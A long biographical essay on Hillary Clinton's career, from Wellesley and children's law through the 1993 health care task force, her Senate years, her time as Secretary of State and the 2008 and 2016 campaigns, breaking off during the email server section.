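# Hillary Clinton: a professional biography

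## Education, legal career and years as First Lady, 1965–2001

Hillary Rodham Clinton (born 1947) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician. She was First Lady of the United States from 1993 to 2001, senator for New York from 2001 to 2009 and Secretary of State from 2009 to 2013. She ran for president in 2008 and again in 2016, when she became the first woman to win a major American party's nomination. Since 2023 she has taught at Columbia University.

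These offices carry different powers. A First Lady is the president's wife in her public role. She is unelected and unpaid and cannot give binding orders, though she has an office and a staff of government employees. McLaughlin (2018) notes in *The Unofficial Federal Officer* that Congress, presidents and courts have avoided defining a First Lady's legal status. A senator is one of 100, two from each state, and serves a six-year term. Senators vote on laws and budgets, confirm or reject the president's nominees and consent to treaties, but a single senator cannot pass a law or direct a government department. The Secretary of State runs the American foreign ministry, its embassies and most of its negotiations. The president chooses the secretary, subject to the Senate's approval, and can dismiss them at any time. The president also makes the final decisions on policy and commands the armed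 forces.

### Wellesley, Yale and children's law

Clinton grew up in a conservative Methodist household in a suburb of Chicago, and as a teenager she volunteered for Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate. In 1965 she entered Wellesley College, a women's college in Massachusetts, and led its Young Republicans in her first year. The civil rights movement and the Vietnam War gradually changed her politics. By her third year she supported Eugene McCarthy, an antiwar Democrat running for president, but in the summer of 1968 she still interned for House Republicans and helped Nelson Rockefeller's late bid for the Republican nomination. She left the party for good after its convention that year, where she heard what she took to be veiled racism.

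Her fellow students elected her president of the college government in early 1968. After the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. she organised a two-day strike and worked with black students to bring more black students and teachers to Wellesley. She also helped to keep the college free of the disruptions common elsewhere. Her final-year thesis shows the same preference for working inside institutions. In it she criticised the tactics of Saul Alinsky, a radical organiser who taught poor neighbourhoods to win concessions by confrontation. While she was First Lady the White House asked Wellesley to restrict access to the thesis, which encouraged speculation about it. In 1969 she became the first student to speak at a Wellesley commencement. In her speech she rebuked the previous speaker, Senator Edward Brooke, a moderate Republican whose election she had supported. The audience stood and applauded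 for seven minutes, and *Life* magazine ran an article about her.

While at Yale Law School, she worked at the university's Child Study Center and on child abuse cases at the local hospital. She graduated in 1973 and then became a staff attorney at the Children's Defense Fund, a new advocacy group led by her mentor Marian Wright Edelman. Her work for children and families had clearly begun at Yale, although the biography on Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Advisory Board* page dates it from her job at the Fund.

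Her first scholarly article, "Children Under the Law", appeared in the *Harvard Educational Review* in late 1973. American law treated everyone below the age of majority as incompetent, so a baby and a seventeen-year-old had much the same legal standing. She called children "powerless individuals" and argued that courts should presume a child competent to hold and exercise a right unless someone brought evidence that the particular child was not. A judge could still find that a small child was unable to decide. Scholars in the field often cited the article. Her opponents took it up in 1992, when the conservative commentator Pat Buchanan caricatured its argument about the burden of proof by telling the Republican convention that she wanted twelve-year-olds to be able to sue their parents.

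### Washington and Arkansas

In 1974 she joined the staff of the House Judiciary Committee's impeachment inquiry into President Richard Nixon, who resigned that August. She had failed the Washington, D.C., bar exam but passed the Arkansas one, and she moved to Arkansas to join Bill Clinton, whom she had met at Yale. They married in 1975. At the University of Arkansas she was one of two women on the law faculty and the first director of its legal aid clinic. In 1977 she joined the Rose Law Firm in Little Rock, and two years later she became its first woman partner. She practised mainly patent and intellectual property law and took children's cases without a fee. President Jimmy Carter appointed her to the board of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for the poor, and she chaired it from 1978 to 1980.

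Her husband's election as governor complicated this career. The firm did business for the state, and his Republican opponent in 1986 called that a conflict of interest. The Clintons answered that the firm excluded its state fees when calculating her share of the profits. She also sat on the board of Walmart, an Arkansas company and a client of the firm, from 1986 to 1992.

In 1983 Governor Clinton made her chair of the Arkansas Education Standards Committee. The committee's reforms set state standards for curriculum and class sizes and required teachers to take a test. The teachers' union fought the test for a long time but lost. By 1993 she had therefore led one large, successful reform for her husband without holding elected office.

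### The health care task force and the courts

On 25 January 1993, five days into his presidency, Bill Clinton announced a task force on health care reform and named Hillary Clinton its chair, hoping she would repeat her success in Arkansas. More than 37 million Americans had no health insurance. The other members were cabinet secretaries and senior White House officials. Ira Magaziner, a business consultant and old friend of the president, ran a much larger set of working groups that gathered information and drafted options for the task force.

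Three outside groups, including an association of physicians, sued for access to the task force's meetings. They relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which required committees advising the president to meet in public, keep minutes and balance their membership. The act exempted committees made up wholly of full-time government officers or employees, and everyone on the task force met that description except, perhaps, Clinton, its chair. Precedent was also unfavorable. In 1977 the Justice Department had advised that Rosalynn Carter, then First Lady, could serve on a presidential commission only in an honorary capacity, whether or not she was paid.

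A trial judge held in March 1993 that Hillary Clinton was neither an officer nor an employee of the government. The appeals court reversed him on 22 June. Judge Silberman (1993), in *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, Inc. v. Clinton*, relied on a statute that gives staff to a president's spouse who helps with the president's duties. He reasoned that Congress had in effect recognised the spouse as a kind of presidential assistant. He added that the president could have put her chief of staff on the task force without difficulty, so it would be odd if her own presence changed its legal character. Silberman had doubts, because nobody had appointed her to anything and he wondered how a president could remove her. He decided as he did mainly to avoid the harder question of whether Congress may force a president to take advice in public at all.

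In *Association of American Physicians & Surgeons, Inc. v. Clinton*, the court held that Clinton was a government employee for the purposes of one statute and declined to decide her status under any other. A concurring opinion criticized the government's lawyers more sharply. They had called her the equivalent of an employee, then an officer or an employee, then an officer, and had finally refused to choose.

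By then the victory had little practical value, because the task force had closed down at the end of May after at least 20 closed meetings and one public hearing. The dispute over the working groups went on until December 1994, when Lamberth (1994), the trial judge, dismissed the case as moot in *Association of American Physicians v. Clinton*.

### How the plan would have worked

Policy specialists called the model "managed competition within a budget". People under 65 would get their insurance through a regional purchasing body called an alliance, while older people stayed in Medicare, the existing federal program. Employers would have to pay into the alliance, which would offer a choice of private plans with the same standard benefits so that people could compare prices. Insurers would have to accept everyone, including people who were already ill. Insurers with older or sicker members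 would receive more money, which would remove much of the financial incentive to attract only healthy people.

The employer's share was 80 per cent of the average premium in the alliance, whichever plan the worker picked. If the average was $4,000 a year, the employer would pay $3,200, and the worker would pay $400 for a $3,600 plan or $1,800 for a $5,000 plan. Because workers paid the full difference, the designers expected insurers to compete on price. The Heritage Foundation's *A Guide to the Clinton Health Plan*, a hostile account from a conservative think tank, says the plan capped employers' costs at 3.5 per cent of payroll for small firms and up to 7.9 per cent for large ones, with public subsidies making up the difference.

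The designers relied on competition but also set a legal limit on how fast the average premium in each alliance could rise. In *What Happened to Health Care Reform?* (1995), Paul Starr, a Princeton sociologist who helped write the plan, described how that limit became so strict. The Congressional Budget Office, which produces Congress's official cost estimates, would credit competition with few savings, and the president had opted for broad benefits, including prescription drugs for the elderly. Only tight caps could hold down the official estimates.

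### Why it never reached a vote

The White House had wanted to move the plan through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but Robert Byrd, the senator who guarded the chamber's rules, refused. The plan had to wait until Congress passed the budget in August 1993, and would then need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. The president presented it to Congress on 22 September. The First Lady then testified before five congressional committees, by most accounts very well, but the 1,342-page bill did not arrive until November.

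Public approval of the Clinton health plan fell from 71 to 43 per cent within twelve months, with heavy losses among the elderly and among Democrats, according to *What Happened to Americans' Support for the Clinton Health Plan?* (1995), published in the policy journal *Health Affairs*. The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol considered the period from September 1993 to March 1994 decisive. Supporters never explained what an alliance was, and in February 1994 only one American in four claimed to know. Interest groups spent more than $100 million on the fight, according to one count cited in Skocpol's *The Time Is Never Ripe* (1995), and the Republican strategist William Kristol urged his party to kill the plan rather than bargain over it.

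The US Chamber of Commerce then dropped its support for making employers pay, the American Medical Association qualified its own, and Robert Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, abandoned two reform bills he had sponsored. Early in 1994 the press also took up Whitewater, a failed Arkansas land venture in which the Clintons had invested, and an independent counsel began to investigate it. In September 2000 Robert Ray, the last independent counsel on the case, closed the inquiry, finding insufficient evidence to prove that either of the Clintons had committed a crime.

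Democrats controlled both houses of Congress but were split between several rival plans, and neither house had a majority for the employer mandate. Without the mandate, universal coverage had no funding, because few members would vote for a broad tax instead. George Mitchell, the Democratic leader in the Senate, tried a weaker version in August 1994 and abandoned the effort on 26 September, before any version had come to a floor vote. Hillary Clinton's approval rating, in the high 50s for most of 1993, fell to 44 per cent by April 1994 and 35 per cent by September. Republicans won both houses in November.

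### Whose failure was it?

Her own explanation has changed a little. In her 2003 memoir she conceded that her political inexperience was one of many causes. In 2005 she said she had learned the value of small steps and of working with the other party. In 2007 she said that "both the process and the plan were flawed".

Starr thinks that Hillary Clinton has taken too much of the blame. In an article for The American Prospect (2007), he wrote that Bill Clinton had chosen the model in September 1992, before she was involved, and that the president himself ran the meetings that decided the details. When she spoke to Starr, she called it "my husband's plan". The task force, he says, disbanded without making any recommendations. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement of June 1993, which Silberman quotes, that the task force had formulated proposals and presented them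 to the president. Starr was also defending his own work, at a time when Hillary Clinton was running for president. But he had first-hand knowledge of the events, and Bill Clinton told two journalists much the same about the decision to press on with the full plan after Byrd's refusal: "This is entirely my mistake, no one else's."

Skocpol hardly discusses Hillary Clinton as a cause of the health plan's failure. She compares the plan with Social Security, the federal pension scheme of 1935, which promised people money without changing the services they were used to. The Clinton plan offered most insured families little new money and a great deal of new regulation, which made it easy to frighten them, and she suspects it might have failed even with better salesmanship. In a reply, Starr (1997) accepted her criticism of the administration's language but not her emphasis on the budget rules.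 He argued that those rules forced tight regulation only because the president had already chosen such a large programme. The Catholic Health Association's *A Healthcare Reform Postmortem* reports that other analysts, who met in January 1995, blamed many connected factors rather than a single one.

On this evidence, the president chose the model and the timetable, but Clinton still bears some responsibility. Starr himself regrets that the White House spent months designing a bill when it should have been negotiating one, and she chaired that effort. He also concedes that her role confused the issue, because people's feelings about the Clintons affected their views of the policy. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* test in which more than 70 per cent of focus-group members liked a description of the plan, but approval dropped by 30 to 40 points when they saw the Clinton name on it. As the president's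 wife, she could not resign and take some of the blame with her, as a cabinet secretary could have. The American Prospect noted that when she released a new health plan as a candidate in 2007, she told reporters that this one was "100 percent my plan".

### Children's health insurance

After 1994 the White House played down her role in policy, and she turned to smaller measures, several of them about children. The largest was the State Children's Health Insurance Program of 1997. It gives states federal money to insure children whose families earn too much for Medicaid, the public insurance program for the poor, but cannot afford private insurance. Each state designs its own version within federal rules and pays part of the cost. The program places no new duties on employers. In 1995 Skocpol had doubted that reformers could make progress by starting with children, but she proved too pessimistic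 on this point.

Clinton's share of the credit became an issue in her 2008 campaign, when she listed the programme among her achievements. Its main sponsors in the Senate were Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Orrin Hatch, a Republican. In the spring of 1997 her husband's administration had worked against an early version of their proposal, fearing that it would wreck a budget agreement with the Republicans. Hatch said in 2008 that Kennedy deserved the credit and she did not. Kennedy had said in 2007 that the programme would not exist if she had not pushed for it from inside the White House, although he went on to endorse her rival, Barack Obama. Hatch was describing the public negotiations, in which a First Lady has no vote and no formal part, and Kennedy was describing pressure on the president and his staff. It seems fair to say that she helped to bring the administration round and later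 campaigned to get children enrolled, though the idea and the votes came from the Senate.

### The Beijing speech

On 5 September 1995 she spoke in Beijing at the United Nations' Fourth World Conference on Women. Many people in Washington had not wanted her to go. That summer China had arrested Harry Wu, a human rights campaigner and American citizen, and expelled him only days before the conference. Once the trip was settled, Chinese officials and people in her husband's administration pressed her to soften her speech.

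She argued that governments had been wrong to treat the abuse of women as a matter of custom or family life, separate from human rights. She listed abuses and called each one a violation of human rights: the killing of baby girls, the sale of women into prostitution, the burning of brides over dowries, rape in war, violence at home, genital mutilation, forced abortion and forced sterilisation. If these were human rights violations, a government could no longer dismiss foreign criticism of them as interference in its culture. She summed up her argument by saying that "human rights are women's rights and women's rights are human rights".

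She did not name China in the list, but the country's one-child policy made the references to forced abortion and sterilisation hard to miss. She also openly criticised the treatment of the independent women's groups, whose forum the Chinese authorities had moved to a town well outside the capital. Chinese state media gave the speech almost no coverage.

Feminist campaigners had used the slogan "Women's rights are human rights" since the 1980s, before Clinton adopted it, and a UN conference in Vienna had accepted the principle in 1993. The governments at the Beijing conference included the sentence in their closing declaration, which is not legally binding.

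## Senator and Secretary of State, 2001–2013

Clinton was still First Lady when she ran in 2000 for the New York Senate seat of Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat who was retiring after holding it since 1977. She had never lived in the state until the Clintons bought a house there in 1999, and she responded to criticism that she was an outsider by visiting all 62 counties. She won 55 per cent of the vote to 43 per cent for Rick Lazio, a Republican congressman, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Federal Elections 2000*. She was the first president's wife to win elected office, as ABC News' *Hillary Clinton Wins N.Y. Senate Race* noted on election night. In 2006 she won a second term by 67 per cent to 31 against John Spencer, a former mayor of Yonkers. Her main committees covered the environment and public works, health and education, the budget and, from 2003, the armed services.

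### Money for New York

Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Clinton and Chuck Schumer, New York's other senator, went to the Oval Office to ask President George W. Bush for an extra $20 billion. She had already named that figure on the Senate floor. According to The Irish Times' *New York fund whittled down from $20b to $8b*, Bush checked the number with Schumer and agreed immediately. CNN (2001) reported her public thanks to him the next day.

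Getting the money took longer. In December Congress approved only $8.2 billion in emergency aid, and Clinton and Schumer complained about the pace. News On 6's *Bush proposes more aid to New York, surpassing $20 billion pledge* reported that the White House budget director likened the New Yorkers' efforts to a "little money-grubbing game" and later regretted the remark. In March 2002 Bush said he would ask for another $5.5 billion, and he signed a law containing $5 billion in tax breaks. *New Funds Push WTC Transit Jobs* (2002), in the construction trade magazine ENR, put the new total at $21.2 billion.

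*Disaster Assistance* (Hecker, 2003), testimony from Congress's audit office, gave a slightly lower figure of about $20 billion. A quarter of that was an estimate of what taxpayers would save, not money paid to the city. Hecker also noted that the government had never before fixed the amount of aid so early after a disaster. The federal relief agency then interpreted its rules broadly to make sure it spent its full share, and Congress paid for better transport links than the ones the attacks had destroyed. The early promise therefore worked in New York's favour. Clinton shares the credit for it, because Bush said in *Remarks Following a Meeting With the Governor, the Mayor* (2002) that he had made his pledge to both senators, the governor and the whole congressional delegation.

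### The Iraq vote

In the autumn of 2002 Bush asked Congress to pass the Iraq War Resolution, which would authorise him to use force against Iraq. Clinton explained her vote in a speech on 10 October, which Salon's *In their own words* (2002) printed in full. She treated it as beyond doubt that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's dictator, had been rebuilding his chemical and biological weapons and his nuclear programme since United Nations inspectors left in 1998. She also said he had sheltered members of al-Qaida, though she saw no evidence linking him to the September 11 attacks.

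Clinton rejected two ways of disarming Saddam Hussein. She thought an immediate attack with few allies could set a precedent that Russia might cite against Georgia, India against Pakistan or China against Taiwan. Waiting for the Security Council to approve force would let any member with a veto block action, as Russia had over Kosovo. She wanted Bush to seek a UN resolution demanding unlimited inspections. If Saddam complied, he would lose his weapons without a war, and if he refused, the United States could attack with far more support. She reasoned that a large bipartisan vote for the congressional resolution authorizing force would help Bush at the UN and so make war less likely. The congressional resolution did not put diplomacy first as firmly as she wished, but she was willing to "take the president at his word" that he would try to avoid war. She called her decision to support it probably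 the hardest she had ever made.

Two Democrats had pointed out a weakness in this reasoning minutes before she spoke. In the Congressional Record's *Authorization of the Use of United States Armed Forces Against Iraq* (2002), Paul Sarbanes asks Robert Byrd whether Bush could still go to war if the facts about Iraq's weapons changed after the vote. Byrd replies that Bush could, with no time limit. They add that Congress would struggle to take the power back, because a president can veto a repeal and overriding the veto requires two-thirds of both houses. Edward Kennedy had proposed that Congress support inspections first and vote on war only if they failed.

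Clinton voted that day on two amendments that would have tightened the terms. She supported Byrd's, which would have ended the authority after a year unless the president extended it, but it won only 31 votes. She opposed Carl Levin's, which would have authorised force only under a new UN resolution, and the Senate rejected it 75 to 24, as ProPublica's *Senate Vote 235* records. ProPublica's *All the Things Hillary Clinton's Book Doesn't Say About Iraq*, an article by one of her biographers, treats her vote against Levin's amendment as a reason to doubt her later claim that she had been voting for diplomacy. That vote was at least consistent with her speech, in which she had objected to giving the Security Council the last word.

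The resolution passed by 77 votes to 23 in the early hours of 11 October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Backs War on Iraq*, 29 Democrats voted for it and 21 against. That November the Security Council unanimously demanded full inspections, much as Clinton had hoped, and the inspectors returned. Bush invaded in March 2003 before they had finished, and Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons. Clinton had misjudged Bush, though not the UN, and the resolution she had voted for let him decide whether to go to war.

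Senators had access to a 92-page secret intelligence estimate, which described the State and Energy departments' doubts about Iraq's nuclear programme in more detail than the five-page public version. Beinart (2014), in *Why Hillary's Iraq Vote Explanation Rings Hollow*, points out that Clinton has never claimed to have read it, although Bob Graham, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had urged Democrats to read it two days before her speech. She says she received full briefings. Beinart concedes that the estimate might not have changed her vote, since her own advisers believed the weapons claims and two Democratic senators who read it still voted yes. Graham later said that it had helped to persuade him to vote no, but at the time he attacked the resolution as "too timid" because it did not let Bush pursue more terrorist groups. Reading the estimate would have mattered more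 for what Clinton said about al-Qaida. ProPublica found that her claim was false, that the estimate did not support it and that no other Democratic senator had gone so far.

For years Clinton said only that the vote would never have taken place had Congress known the truth. That answer hurt her in the 2008 presidential primaries against Barack Obama, an early opponent of the Iraq war. She did not admit she had been wrong until her 2014 memoir, *Hard Choices*, which WHYY's *Hillary (finally!) admits she screwed up on Iraq* quotes: "But I still got it wrong. Plain and simple."

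Beinart attributes the delay to her advisers' fear that Republicans would accuse her of changing her mind for political gain. Clinton denied that politics had held her back. In remarks quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Hillary*, she said that the smart move among Democrats would have been to recant early, and that she had not wanted to break faith with the troops. Her point is fair about the primaries, but her advisers were also thinking about the general election. In GBH's *Hillary Clinton* (2014), she told an interviewer that the mistake had made her more sceptical and humble about such decisions. The American Conservative's *Clinton Learned Nothing From the Iraq War* disputes this, finding no sign of that change in any later debate about using force.

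### Secretary of State and smart power

Obama asked her to be Secretary of State within weeks of winning the 2008 election. She refused at first. Her husband agreed to limits on his fundraising and other activities to avoid conflicts with her work. The Senate confirmed her by 94 votes to 2 on 21 January 2009.

At her confirmation hearing, Clinton promised "smart power", her name for combining military force with diplomacy, aid, technology and advocacy of rights, and said that diplomacy would lead. In practice this meant building up a State Department that had lost influence to the Pentagon, especially in Iraq, where the military had taken over some diplomatic work. She assigned one of her two deputies to manage the department's money and win more from Congress, and she began a regular review of diplomacy and aid modelled on the Pentagon's planning reviews. Spending on the State Department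 and foreign aid rose by about 7 per cent in her first full budget year. Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, publicly supported larger budgets for her department.

### Internet freedom

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had attacked its systems and that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. Nine days later Clinton gave a speech at the Newseum, a museum of journalism in Washington. She argued for a "freedom to connect", meaning that governments should not prevent people from reaching the internet, websites or each other. Technology Liberation Front's *Hillary Clinton's Historic Speech on Global Internet Freedom* (2010) highlights her statement that the U.S. government was "committed to helping promote Internet freedom".

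She promised support for software that bypasses censorship, pressed China to investigate the attack on Google and said that the United States would raise the issue at the UN. In the embassy's text, *U.S. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's Remarks on Internet Freedom* (2010), she also announced a "standing effort" with companies, universities and campaign groups to apply new technology to diplomatic goals. These were policy statements that no treaty or penalty backed up. In *Clinton's Speech on Internet Freedom a Turning Point for Freedom of Expression*, Massimino (2010), writing as head of Human Rights First, still welcomed them as a major change.

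The State Department followed up with grants. By February 2011 it had awarded more than $20 million over three years, some of it before the speech, and it planned to award another $25 million that year. Clinton opened a second speech that month, *Remarks on Internet Freedom* (2011), with the Egyptian government's shutdown of the country's internet during mass protests. In July 2012 the UN Human Rights Council, with American backing, adopted a nonbinding resolution affirming that people have the same rights online as offline.

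By then critics were accusing her of inconsistency. In November 2010 the website WikiLeaks had begun to publish about 250,000 State Department cables. Clinton condemned the release, and Amazon and PayPal cut off their services to WikiLeaks amid political pressure. On the day of her second speech, government lawyers were in court seeking the Twitter records of people connected with the site. She replied that the affair had begun with a theft, that diplomats need some secrecy and that the administration had not forced any company to act. This was a reasonable answer about the soldier who took the cables, but a weaker one about WikiLeaks, which had published them, as had several newspapers. The critics gained much stronger evidence in 2013, after she had left office, when Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of American surveillance of the internet.

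### Sanctions on Iran

Obama began by offering Iran talks about its nuclear programme. When these stalled in late 2009, Clinton worked to win other powers' support for sanctions. Russia and China had vetoes in the Security Council and business interests in Iran, so American negotiators accepted a text that largely spared their energy trade with Iran. In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to agree to send some of its enriched uranium abroad. Clinton saw the offer as a way to delay sanctions, and the next day she announced that all five permanent members had agreed on a draft. The Council adopted it in June by 12 votes to 2, with Brazil and Turkey against. The resolution banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran and called on governments to inspect suspicious cargo and watch Iranian banks.

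These measures were modest, but they gave other governments grounds for much tougher ones. In December 2011 Congress passed a law that threatened foreign banks handling payments for Iranian oil. Banks were exempt if their country was significantly reducing its purchases. The administration had opposed the law, fearing it would divide the coalition, but Clinton then used the exemptions to bargain with Japan, India, South Korea and China. She granted them as those countries cut their imports. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012, and Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half.

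That same month she sent an aide, Jake Sullivan, to Oman for secret preliminary talks with Iranian officials. Serious bargaining began in 2013, after she had left office, and her successor, John Kerry, completed the nuclear agreement in July 2015. Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment and wider inspections in return for sanctions relief. Clinton helped create the pressure that made a bargain attractive to Iran, though Congress and the Treasury deserve much of the credit for making that pressure severe. The agreement also depended on Iran electing a new president and on Obama's willingness to let Iran continue some enrichment. President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

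### The intervention in Libya

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi, their ruler since 1969. By mid-March his forces were approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and he had threatened to hunt his opponents down house by house. Clinton was wary of intervening at first, but came to support it after the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone and she met a rebel leader, Mahmoud Jibril, in Paris. Gates and Vice President Joe Biden opposed intervention. Gates later recalled that Obama had described the decision as 51–49, and Gates believed Clinton's support had tipped the balance.

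She also did much of the diplomacy, securing promises of Arab participation and persuading Russia not to use its veto. On 17 March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO's air campaign kept Gaddafi's forces out of Benghazi, then continued for seven months while the rebels overthrew him. They killed him in October. Libyans elected a congress in July 2012, but the militias kept their weapons, and in 2014 the country split between rival governments and fell into civil war. Islamic State seized the coastal city of Sirte the following year.

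Critics argue that the allies exaggerated the danger to civilians and then turned a mission to protect them into regime change. The political scientist Alan Kuperman estimated that NATO's intervention made the war about six times longer and increased its death toll at least sevenfold, though any such estimate depends on a guess about what Gaddafi would have done in Benghazi. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the government had failed to verify the threat to civilians. Obama said that failing to plan for the aftermath was probably his worst mistake.

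Clinton defended the decision in a 2015 debate as "smart power at its best". She argued that Gaddafi had threatened a massacre, that European and Arab allies had asked for help and that inaction could have produced another Syria. She also pointed to Libya's 2012 election and said that the country's new leaders had resisted a foreign security force. Her defence is more convincing about the decision in March than about the months that followed. In 2002 she had wanted UN support and a broad coalition before any attack on Iraq, and had warned in her Iraq speech that "not all consequences are predictable" once bombs fall. The Libyan campaign had UN support and a broad coalition, but these did not provide a plan for governing the country.

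### The Benghazi inquiries

On the night of 11 September 2012, militants attacked the American diplomatic compound in Benghazi and then a nearby CIA base. They killed four Americans, including the ambassador, Christopher Stevens.

Clinton convened a review board, as the law required, and chose four of its five members. Its chairman was Thomas Pickering, a retired diplomat. In December 2012 the board found that security at the compound in Benghazi had been "grossly inadequate" to deal with the attack. Officials in Washington had left the compound short of trained guards despite requests from the embassy in Tripoli, and it relied on a local militia. The board blamed poor leadership in two State Department bureaus and did not fault Clinton personally. She accepted all 29 of its recommendations. Republicans objected that the board had never formally interviewed her. She told Congress in January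 2013 that she took responsibility, but said the requests for more security had not reached her.

The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in January 2014 that the Benghazi attacks had been preventable, because the State Department had known of the growing danger and had neither strengthened the compound nor closed it. That November, the Republican-led House Intelligence Committee rejected the claim that anyone had ordered CIA rescuers to stand down. The administration's first public account had linked the attack to a protest against an anti-Islamic video. No protest had taken place in Benghazi, and the House committee found that early intelligence had been contradictory.

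A special House committee, also led by Republicans, questioned Clinton for most of a day in October 2015 and published an 800-page report in June 2016. The committee criticised the military's slow response and the department's judgement of the risks, but it found no new evidence of wrongdoing by her. Two of its members, Jim Jordan and Mike Pompeo, wrote separately that she had misled the public. They had some evidence, since on the night of the attack she had privately told her daughter that a group like al-Qaida was responsible. The committee's investigation also helped reveal her private email server.

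### How her tenure was judged

Clinton left office on 1 February 2013 after visiting 112 countries, more than any earlier Secretary of State, but without a signature agreement. Michael O'Hanlon, a foreign policy scholar and an admirer, conceded that few big problems had been solved during her tenure. This was partly because Obama's White House kept the largest decisions for itself, and special envoys handled much of the work on Afghanistan and on peace between Israel and the Palestinians.

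Her supporters credit her with less tangible gains, including repairing relations with allies after the Iraq War, shifting American attention towards Asia and making the treatment of women a regular part of diplomacy, as she had urged in Beijing in 1995. She also helped to broker a ceasefire in Gaza in November 2012. Her supporters' favourite example used to be Burma, which she visited in 2011 to encourage its military rulers to open up the political system. They freed political prisoners and allowed competitive elections, but the army seized power again in 2021.

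## Presidential campaigns of 2008 and 2016, and What Happened

Clinton announced her first campaign for president on 20 January 2007, a few weeks into her second Senate term. She led national polls of Democrats for most of that year, and on 31 December she had 42 per cent to 23 per cent for Barack Obama, a first-term senator from Illinois. She emphasised her experience, while Obama campaigned on change. Her Iraq vote was a weakness against him, but not against John Edwards, the other leading candidate, who had voted the same way.

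Clinton came third in the first contest, the Iowa caucuses of 3 January 2008, behind Obama and Edwards. Five days later she won the New Hampshire primary, which every poll had predicted she would lose. After Obama beat her two to one in South Carolina, Edwards dropped out, leaving the race between Clinton and Obama.

### Delegates and votes in 2008

The Democrats formally choose their presidential candidate at a national convention. In 2008, about four-fifths of the convention votes belonged to pledged delegates, whom each state allocated according to its primary or caucus result. A primary is an ordinary ballot, while a caucus is a local meeting that can take two hours or more and draws far fewer voters. The remaining votes belonged to superdelegates, the party officials and office-holders who could back any candidate. A candidate needed 2,117 votes to win the nomination.

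Obama finished with 1,763 pledged delegates and Clinton with 1,640, although each had won more than 17 million votes. Clinton argued that she had won more votes than Obama, a claim that depended on counting Michigan, which had voted earlier than the party allowed. Obama had taken his name off the ballot there, and her count included about 328,000 Michigan votes for her and none for him.

Under the party's rules, the margin of victory in a state mattered more than the state's size. Any candidate who reached 15 per cent took a share of the delegates roughly in proportion to the vote, so a modest win in a large state produced only a small gain. Sizemore (2008), a lawyer who analysed the results for a University of Virginia politics newsletter, compares New Jersey with Idaho. Clinton won New Jersey by ten points, with more than 1.1 million people voting, and came out 11 delegates ahead of Obama.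 He gained 12 delegates on her in Idaho's caucuses, where about 21,000 people took part, because he won by a much larger margin.

Sizemore put Obama's final lead at 117 delegates, slightly different from the usual count. Obama had a net gain of 153 from the caucuses. Clinton recovered 12 in the contested primaries and 24 in Florida and Michigan, which the party had penalised for voting early. Without Obama's caucus landslides, she would have finished narrowly ahead.

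The caucus format itself seems to have helped Obama. Texas held a primary and caucuses on the same day, and only primary voters could attend the caucuses. Clinton won the primary by four points and lost the caucuses by 12, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford. Obama's supporters were keener, and many were better off and could perhaps spare the time more easily. The essay attributes another quarter of his lead to the formula for dividing delegates among the states, which gave more delegates per Democratic voter to small and Republican-leaning states, where Obama did well.

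### The February contests

These rules were public, and Obama's staff had prepared for them. CBS News' *Obama Advantage Grew From Long-Term Plan* reports that his delegate director spent much of 2007 looking for districts where he could pick up delegates, even in states he expected to lose. Clinton's campaign expected to settle the race on Super Tuesday, 5 February, when 22 states voted. In Washington state, which had 78 delegates, Obama had offices in at least seven cities, while Clinton's state director had no office until three days before the caucuses.

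Clinton won California and New York on Super Tuesday, but Obama took 15 more delegates that day. He won every contest over the following week, and his lead grew from about 30 to 135. She had already lent her campaign $5 million and had no money or organisation ready for a long race. She went on to win Ohio, Pennsylvania and several other states, but because the loser of each contest still collected delegates, she could not catch up without a series of landslides.

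The nomination then depended on the superdelegates. Clinton began 2008 well ahead among them, but as the spring went on, the undecided ones chose Obama by more than two to one. He passed the threshold for the nomination on 3 June, with 395 superdelegates to her 286. She ended her campaign four days later, endorsed him and campaigned for him that autumn.

Clinton won the states with the most delegates, and she would have led by more than 260 if each state had given all of its delegates to the winner. Sizemore rightly adds that both candidates would have campaigned differently under that system. Her campaign's neglect of the caucuses looks like the most avoidable cause of her defeat. The Los Angeles Times' *From underdog to alpha* points out that many of the campaign's decision-makers had never worked on a presidential primary. However, organisation alone would not have been enough for Obama.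 Don Fowler, a former party chairman who supported Clinton, told CBS News that the same plan would have failed with a less attractive candidate.

### The 2016 nomination

Clinton announced her second campaign in April 2015. Her main opponent was Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont who called himself a democratic socialist. He criticised her Iraq vote and the large fees that banks had paid her for speeches after she left the State Department. Sanders won most of the caucuses, as Obama had in 2008, but Clinton won 34 contests to his 23 and 55 per cent of the vote to his 43.

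Sanders's supporters objected that hundreds of superdelegates had endorsed Clinton early and made her victory look inevitable. Those endorsements may well have helped her, but she also beat him by 2,205 to 1,846 among pledged delegates, whom voters had chosen. On 26 July 2016 the convention made her the first woman nominated for president by a major American party. The Republicans had nominated Donald Trump, a businessman and television personality who had never held public office.

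### The private email server

From 2009 to 2013 Clinton used a private server at her house in Chappaqua, New York, for all her official email instead of a State Department account. She later said she had wanted the convenience of carrying one device. The arrangement kept her messages out of the department's archive, and in 2014 the department asked her for them. Her lawyers handed over about 30,000 work emails and held back a similar number that they judged private, which a contractor later deleted.

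The public learned of the server in March 2015, and Clinton told reporters that month that she had not emailed classified material to anyone. The FBI began an investigation that summer. In May 2016 the State Department's inspector general concluded that she should have asked permission to use the server and would not have received it.

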